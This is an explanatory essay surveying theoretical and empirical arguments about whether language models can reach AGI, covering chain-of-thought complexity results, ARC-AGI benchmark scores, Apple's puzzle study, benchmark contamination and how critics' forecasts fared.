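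Real transformers use "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn proved a weaker result for these transformers: changing one symbol in a long input of n symbols changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs transformers that do recognise parity. As Hahn's result requires, their confidence shrinks as the input gets longer, until they give the right answer a probability only just above a half. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixes this. The limit was therefore partly due to an idealised kind of attention, and a small change to the design removed the rest.

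### How writing adds steps

A model that writes a token and then reads it back gets another pass through all its layers. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens therefore gives a 100-layer model about 100,000 consecutive rounds of revision instead of 100. For the cup problem, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and one swap, so it is easy to work out in one pass.

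*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this. A transformer with a chain of T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates, even with a fixed number of bits per number. Roughly, it writes the value of one gate per token, after looking up the values of that gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs from these records. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, then finds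 the machine's last visit to that position and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.

They concluded that if the length of the chain can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. This covers linear equations, street networks and if-then rules. The proof relies on slightly idealised attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers, but the basic limit no longer applies. Transformers with chains of this length still cannot solve problems outside P, but ordinary computers have no quick method for those problems either.

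But the chain has to be long enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a chain whose length grows only as log n leaves the model inside TC⁰. If each token is a 0 or a 1 and the chain has ten tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all at once and pick out the one the model would have written. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites proofs that parity, multiplication and finding a median each need a chain whose length is at least proportional to n, though these proofs apply only to hard attention. Long chains can take a lot of computation, since a chain of n² tokens for a 10,000-token input would have 100 million tokens.

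An outside program can provide the extra steps instead. In the scaffolds paper, the program searches a street network by repeatedly asking the model whether a street leads directly from one place to another, and keeps track of the places it has reached. The model can answer each question in one pass, and the program needs at most N² questions for N places. A critic could fairly say that the program is doing the interesting part, which is the search.

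In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers depend on the chain. They trained small four-layer transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote the running result after every step were always right, at every length up to 128. When the experimenters erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained without a chain did well on short inputs but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer inputs before they failed.

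He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not lower accuracy, because the model could still find the answer among them, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. The theory precisely predicts the results on the cup problem. The mathematics results also fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence because nobody knows how many of those problems the models could solve in a single pass.

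If the unproved assumptions behind the TC⁰ theorem hold, no transformer that answers in a single pass can solve the cup problem at every length. This result does not extend to language models as people now build and use them. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any design parallel enough to train on a huge scale would have the same weakness. A chain of thought largely avoids this trade-off, because the model can process existing text in parallel during training and needs to go one token at a time only when it writes.

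### Can a model learn the solutions that exist?

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist for every problem in P, but not that training would find them. There are some positive results about learning. For example, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for certain artificial tasks, training finds a step-by-step method that also works on inputs longer than those in the training data. No comparable result covers the range of things an AGI would have to learn.

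Experiments are less encouraging. The November 2026 paper on state tracking introduces StateBench, a set of tasks that require a model to track the values of several variables through a series of changes. Each change sets a variable to a stated value in the easier tasks, and adds to its current value or swaps two variables in the harder ones. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on up to 256 changes and given no chain of thought, didn't fully learn the swapping task even at the lengths they had trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a rival design that carries a running memory from one token to the next, learned it perfectly at those lengths. Its best version still worked at about ten times the training length, but not at 64,000 changes.

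This is evidence that the rival design is better at one kind of task. But when researchers trained models of both designs on ordinary text and tested them without first training them on the swapping task, none did better than chance, even though the rival design can represent a solution.

Four commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC⁰ theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the adding task is in TC⁰ and a long enough chain of thought would solve the swapping task. The models have apparently not learned to repeat a simple step tens of thousands of times without error. Few people could do that in their heads, but a patient person with pencil and paper could, and so could a short program that any of these models can write.

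### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun has a different objection to models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of being an error that takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and there is no way back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1% and n at 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% (one answer in 23,000). To be right half the time at that length, the model would need an error rate below about 0.07%. If the argument is right, a chain of thought can hurt as well as help, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong.

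The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to repair. If one answer in ten has an error rate of 10% per token and the rest have no errors, the average is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are entirely correct. Errors tend to cluster like this, since a model that understands a question is likely to get most of the answer right. Most tokens also involve no real decision. If only 20 of the 1,000 do, and each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

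Being able to repair errors makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that a model on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each token, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of noticing and returning. In the long run it is on the right track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, whether it has written 1,000 tokens or 100,000. LeCun would reply that dependence can also make things worse, because a model that has made a mistake is continuing a text unlike those it learned from and may be more likely to make another. That is a reasonable worry, but the formula assumes that models never recover, and how often they do has to be measured.

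Early measurements supported LeCun. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked language models to review their own reasoning without telling them whether it was right, and accuracy usually fell. Training by reward partly changed this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model rewarded only for correct final answers and proper formatting had started to review and revise its steps without being shown how. However, *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a 2026 finding that longer chains of reasoning go with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific problems, though this may be partly because harder problems lead to longer chains.

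Much stronger evidence came from mathematics in the autumn of 2026. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a 41-page paper from OpenAI on the smallest number of operations needed for a Fourier transform, a calculation used in every mobile phone. The paper came with a formal proof in Lean, which an outsider rebuilt and rechecked. At roughly 600 tokens a page, the paper has about 25,000 tokens. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, a model would need an error rate below one in 36,000 tokens to have an even chance of writing the paper correctly. At an error rate of 1%, the chance would be about one in 10¹⁰⁹. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that AI is solving dozens of great open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that he now assumes a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there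 is evidence against it.

These proofs show that systems which write one token at a time can produce long, correct arguments. They don't show how often a first draft is right, because a company can discard failed attempts and Lean can identify exactly where a proof fails, which helps the model correct it. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds but a checker can recognise it, 500 attempts will include a success 99% of the time. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest where nobody can easily check the result, as with a business plan or a long conversation, though even there it gives a reason to expect trouble without proving that the system will fail.

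### Theorems on hallucination

Researchers have also argued from theorems that language models will always hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli gave the most general theorem in 2024. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. The proof assumes that the model answers every question and that any function a computer could calculate can determine the right answers, including one constructed to make the model wrong. The proof applies equally to every other computer program, so it can't count against language models in particular, and an AGI doesn't have to be right about everything.

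Also in 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result closer to practice about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model always names a date and is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the things to which it gives a 30% probability are true. In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues pointed out that a model can avoid such errors by saying that it doesn't know. They blamed benchmarks for encouraging models to guess by giving no credit for that answer.

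## What do failures on unfamiliar problems show about language models?

A chain of thought gives a language model enough steps to solve many kinds of problem, but the model could still be copying those steps from its training data. Many critics think language models do well on tests mainly because they have seen similar questions before, and will fail on problems unlike any they have seen. An AGI has to learn to solve new problems, so if no language model could ever do this, that would rule out language models as an approach to AGI. Several groups have tested language models on unfamiliar problems, and the scores have changed a great deal since 2024.

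### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach the same level at a game, but one needed ten practice rounds and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A system also gets less credit for a skill if it started with more built-in knowledge. To compare machines with people fairly, Chollet wanted tasks that rely only on knowledge everybody has, such as basic geometry and the fact that objects hold together.

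The test he published in 2019, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair is 3 × 3 and the second is 9 × 9. The large grid divides into nine blocks, arranged like the cells of the small one. Wherever the small grid has a coloured cell, the matching block contains a copy of the whole small grid, and the other blocks are empty. For example, if only the top-left and centre cells of the small grid are coloured, the large grid contains two copies of it, in the top-left and centre blocks. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle of this kind. Every puzzle has its own rule, so seeing one helps little with the next.

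Machines did badly for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried one combination of hand-written operations after another. Language models grew enormously during this period without doing much better. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. These scores come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started that year to run the tests.

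The critics were partly right, because scaling up text prediction was not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But developers of language models found this kind of reasoning themselves, and most people would now call it part of the approach.

### How long the failures lasted

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and each puzzle takes people about five minutes. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. A forum post from that time, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that failures on problems people find easy, together with slow progress on them, were strong enough evidence against very near-term AGI. But the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5%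 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

Before that, 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 competition, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the best entry scored 24%. These failures were far from independent, since all the teams worked under the same tight computing limits and with models from the same year.

The designers of these tests look for tasks that people can do and current models cannot. A new version will therefore start with low scores whether or not language models can reach AGI, so the first scores are little evidence either way. How long the scores stay low is more informative. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for five years, while a score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% 16 months after its release.

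ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that rotating the container the right way before dipping it reproduces a pattern in the corner of the screen.

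The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the model's number of actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human number, which guaranteed at least 4% for any completed level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. It therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels (counting later levels for more, as the score does), so slow play alone does not explain its low score.

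ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why they failed. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered the rotation by its fourth step and saw the paint by its sixth, but never connected the two. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris. Sometimes a model passed a level by luck and then applied its wrong theory to the next one.

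These failures looked much like the weakness critics had described, and the analysis offered an explanation of the mechanism. But on the same standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3%. The analysis explained why two particular models failed, but gave no reason why their successors would have to fail in the same way.

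### What the models could remember

A system can get a low score because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability but fails to show it. To find out which, a researcher can change something the ability shouldn't depend on, such as the wording of the question or the form of the answer, and see whether the score changes. ARC-AGI-3 provided an accidental experiment of this kind.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) pointed out that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarised old material instead of deleting it, and changed nothing else about the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's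 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games, so with its memory restored the model scored not far below an ordinary person. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it had excluded each company's own settings from its official scores to keep the comparison fair. Since September, it has published scores both with and without those settings. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and OpenAI with figures Faisal reports. The first row covers the public games, and the other rows cover private ones.

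| Model | Standard setup | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores on the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 70.3% in eight months, which is enough to refute the claim that language models could not learn such games. The right-hand column shows that some of the earlier failures that looked like an inability to learn happened because the test kept the models from remembering. Memory limits weren't the whole explanation, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol with its memory restored still did much worse than GPT-6 Astra without it.

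An odd result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also suggests that memory affects scores. On the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% with a little private reasoning and 35.2% with none, probably because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the setup keeps.

Changing the setup until the model passes may amount to helping it, depending on what the change contains. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, and the company uses them in its ordinary products. Hand-made strategies, however, can contain information about the games. One setup from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so much of the skill was probably in the strategy and did not carry over.

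*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes an intermediate case. Their setup makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% this way without any change to its weights. That score is somewhat inflated because it is for the public games, and the researchers reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better result. It still shows that a model that scored 13.3% could play much better once people had told it how to approach the problem. Whether the model or the people deserve the credit is again the question about added ingredients. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup.

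Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. With its memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. However, its best run cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet's definition does not specify which resources to count when measuring efficiency, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions.

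ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove a system to be an AGI, and maintained this after a system achieved one. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which many real problems lack. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks. Both are right that passing this test is weaker evidence of AGI than the test's name suggests. By the same reasoning, the failures in March were weaker evidence against language models than they seemed.

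### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known argument that reasoning models break down. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that can grow in size while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river crossing, pairs of people share a small boat, and nobody may be with someone else's partner unless their own is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size, and a program checked every move.

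On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did at least as well as those with one. The chain of thought helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model failed completely beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi a little under 80% of the time with seven disks and almost never with eight. It failed at the river crossing with only three pairs. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well under their length limit. Models that were given the method for the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same size, so the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps rather than discovering them.

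Alex Lawsen raised the first objection in a reply written with the model Claude Opus, pointing out that the models had no room to write out the larger solutions. Moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At about ten tokens a move, fifteen disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models got fifteen disks right.

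Lawsen also noticed that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the river crossing was correct.

Defenders of the Apple study answered that neither objection explains where the collapse began. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, which is far below the limit. The river crossing puzzle with three pairs can be solved in eleven crossings. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model that writes one may be remembering it.

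Occasional slips don't explain the collapse very well either. If Claude had a constant chance of error on each move, and completed the 127 moves for seven disks 80% of the time, it should have completed the 255 moves for eight disks about 0.8², or 64%, of the time, but it almost never did. One possible explanation is that the models cut their answers short, since some replies included a note that the remaining moves would be left out because the list was getting too long. The models would then have failed to show an ability they had, though a user who needed the whole list still wouldn't have gotten it.

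In a later paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Their models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. But the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. These crossings are easier than their size suggests, because so many pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, which lets two pairs cross and one pair bring the boat back, repeatedly.

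Meyerson and colleagues then solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used a small model without a long chain of thought and asked it for only one move at a time. An outside program kept track of the disks, asked the model for each move repeatedly, and accepted an answer once the model had given it several more times than any other. If each answer had a 0.2% chance of being wrong and the program required a lead of three, the chance of accepting a wrong move would be about (0.002/0.998)³, or one in 124 million, and the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without an error would be about 99%. If the program asked only once for each move, the chance of an error-free solution would be practically zero.

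The researchers gave the model the method and handled its bookkeeping, so the experiment did not test whether it could find a solution. It does show that a system built around a language model can get past the eight disks at which models collapsed in Apple's tests. Apple's finding now shows only that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long routines by themselves. Newer models can follow longer routines, but the variable-tracking tests in the previous section show that they too eventually lose track.

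### When a high score misleads

A model can also pass a test because the problems were not new to it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, asks models to fix real faults in public software and checks each repair with the software's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Landgrebe and Smith describe the audit behind this decision, which found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official repairs from memory. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those repairs in training. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which includes private software, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Some of that gap is due to the newer test's harder problems.

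Landgrebe and Smith use the audit as evidence that high scores exaggerate what models can do, but it also found errors that make scores too low. OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected working repairs. Those 82 problems mean that at least 16% of the 500-problem benchmark was defective. If none of them could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the top models were already near 80%. More than half of the failures OpenAI examined may therefore be weak evidence about the model's ability, and an unknown number of the successes came from memory.

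Keeping the questions secret only partly solves the problem. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The hidden questions will then resemble something the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC tests. In one chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although neither ARC nor colours appeared in the question.

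The rise from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is probably partly due to practice on similar puzzles. Leaked answers don't fully explain it, because the winning score also rose on the competition's separate set of puzzles, from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes that set as "fully private and theoretically free from leakage", and entrants' programs have to run without internet access.

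The same competition had a track for ARC-AGI-3, which is harder to practise for because each game has its own mechanics. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on that track's public leaderboard. It runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card, and the model's weights don't change while it plays. The system tests guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Some versions were trained on other attempts at such tasks, so this type of task was not entirely new to them.

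ARC Prize also checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and private games. The comparison is harder to interpret because its launch paper says the public games are easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy says the public games are harder.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems avoid most of these difficulties, because training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* collects reactions from August 2026, when OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

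The conjecture is about puzzles like this one. A room contains many dials, each with the same number of positions, and a list of rules such as "dial A is two positions ahead of dial B". If all the rules can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy. We set one dial to any position, and the rules determine the position of every dial linked to it. If that leads to a contradiction, we try the next position. But if one rule in a hundred is wrong, each wrong rule can make every position we work out from it wrong, and we don't know which rules to ignore.

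Khot conjectured that, if the dials have enough positions, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied from one in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same for any percentages closer to 100 and 0, with more positions on the dials. Researchers cared because the conjecture has many consequences. One concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee 88%, unless P = NP.

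Experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a version in which half of the rules can be satisfied, rather than nearly all, and many people took this as a sign that the full conjecture was true. Nobody could prove the full conjecture until OpenAI's model did. Its proof came with a version in Lean, so a computer could check it and readers did not have to rely on whether it sounded convincing. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

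This is very good evidence against the claim that language models can only retrieve and recombine solutions they have seen. The model had read the earlier papers, including the one from 2018, but so had the people trying to prove the conjecture. A list of solved problems is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and there were many by the end of 2026.

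Mathematics is still a special case, because a proof can be checked and a model can practise against the checker. In March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* suggested that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and an exact way to check answers. The proofs meet both conditions. The paper also said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. That claim seems less certain after October. ARC Prize is now preparing a fourth test, due in early 2027, meant to require new ideas.

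### Getting easy questions right every time

A model that solves hard problems may still do badly at things people find easy. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted.

A model may also answer an easy question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Repeating the questions can show whether it lacks an ability or is unreliable. Suppose a model scores 97% on a set of easy questions, which are then repeated so that each counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all five tries. If the model can never answer 3% of the questions and always answers the rest correctly, its score will stay at 97%. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of error on every try, its score will fall to about 86%. A large fall therefore suggests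 unreliability, because the additional failures are on questions the model has answered correctly at least once.

Such slips are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on it for long, unchecked tasks.

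## Have predictions that language models are a dead end held up?

The best-known critics of language models said that the whole approach would stop short of AGI, and they seldom based their case on one benchmark. Some also predicted what would happen in the meantime. Several of those predictions can now be checked, although the main one has no date.

### What the critics said

Gary Marcus argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022) that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He added that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction errors to its size, data and computation, are observations that might stop holding. Marcus (2025) repeats these points in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* and says they were aimed at the idea that AGI would arrive "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips used for training).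 Some people did believe this, including Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022 that it was "all about scale now". Marcus allowed that scaling might be part of the solution, but thought AGI would probably need "genuinely new ideas".

Yann LeCun objects mainly to what language models learn from. He ran Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years, then left to found AMI, a company that builds world models and has reportedly raised $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a July 2026 talk in which LeCun granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but said they will not get us to real intelligence. He thinks a small child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online.

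Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people would say and get no feedback from the world on whether they are right. They also stop learning once training ends. He expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, partly because language models were drawing attention away from other ideas. But in 2025, after reasoning models had begun to solve his puzzles, he said he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five.

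These critics disagree about what language models are missing. Marcus wants to build in more symbolic structure, while Sutton thinks building in human knowledge is the mistake. LeCun wants systems that learn from video, with only a small role for learning by reward, Sutton's speciality. They can't all be right about what is missing, so a forecaster shouldn't count their views as independent evidence for one theory.

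A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) also supports the claim. It covered 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of the field. In the result that critics quote most, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a verdict on language models, but the question was about all current approaches. It was also only about scaling them up, so respondents who answered "unlikely" might still think that language models could produce AGI with an added ingredient.

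The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people either. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and bodies. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 112 people. AAAI warns of this self-selection when discussing the robot questions. Work on the report ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. According to The Decoder, over 60% of respondents also thought that human-like reasoning would need at least half symbolic methods. That view has held up poorly, at least for mathematics, since general-purpose language models were writing Olympiad proofs in ordinary language by July 2025.

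### How the forecasts turned out

LeCun made the clearest forecast that failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because he believed no text explained this. Within about a year, models trained mainly on text could correctly say what happens to the object. His forecast was about what a machine could learn from text, so it was wrong, even though describing what happens to an object is easier than handling one. AAAI's chapter on robots has the same problem, because it claims that everyday common sense "can only come from interaction".

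A forecast from ARC Prize came true. When o3 did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, Chollet wrote that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test, and it scored 3%. The forecast was only about o3, however, and later models passed 90%. Marcus was right that AGI would not come from adding data and chips to the methods of 2022, and developers moved on to other methods. He was also right that models after the early ones would still be unreliable, as the tests on tracking variables show.

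Optimistic predictions about AI have held up no better. Marcus quotes Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, which by most definitions did not happen.

Marcus also predicted in February 2025 that there would be a major correction in the market, "possibly soon". Technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November 2026, in a sell-off that Reuters linked partly to doubts about the returns on AI spending. That was 21 months after the prediction, and it is debatable whether that counts as soon. Share prices are also poor evidence about the technology, because investors can lose money on something that works, as many did on British railways in the 1840s.

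Some forecasts are not due yet. In January 2025 LeCun said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use current kinds of language models as the central part of an AI system. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former adviser at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks look much easier for AI now than when the two agreed the list in 2024, such as learning almost any new video game within hours or translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. But three others require writing a book of Pulitzer quality, writing a screenplay of Oscar quality and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. An AGI with the abilities of an ordinary person would fail all three, so Marcus could win the bet even if AGI existed.

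The broadest claims cannot be checked as they stand. "Real intelligence" has no agreed test, and Sutton gave no date by which other systems would overtake language models. Chollet's estimate of five to ten lost years depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. Supporters of language models also make claims that are hard to check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" once a model's prediction error falls to a certain level, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

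### Has scaling hit a wall?

The prediction error that Pachocki refers to is called loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this number over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

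Researchers have found that loss falls roughly according to the formula

L = aC^(−b) + L₀,

where C is the computation used in training, and a, b and L₀ are numbers chosen to fit the data. L₀ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. There has to be one, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write next, although the floor for a particular method may be higher than it needs to be.

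The formula predicts that gains diminish as computation grows. In the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, the exponent b was about 0.05. With that value, doubling the computation removes 3.4% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times as much computation. A graph of loss against computation on ordinary axes therefore flattens very early, even when the loss follows the formula exactly. If "hitting a wall" means that each improvement takes more computation than the last, scaling has been hitting a wall from the start.

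A real wall would be a floor that language models were about to reach, but data from far above a floor can't show where it is. The table compares two invented curves, one with no floor (L = 3C^(−0.05)) and one with a floor of 1 (L = 1 + 2C^(−0.083)).

| Computation, relative to the first model | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
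| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.13 |
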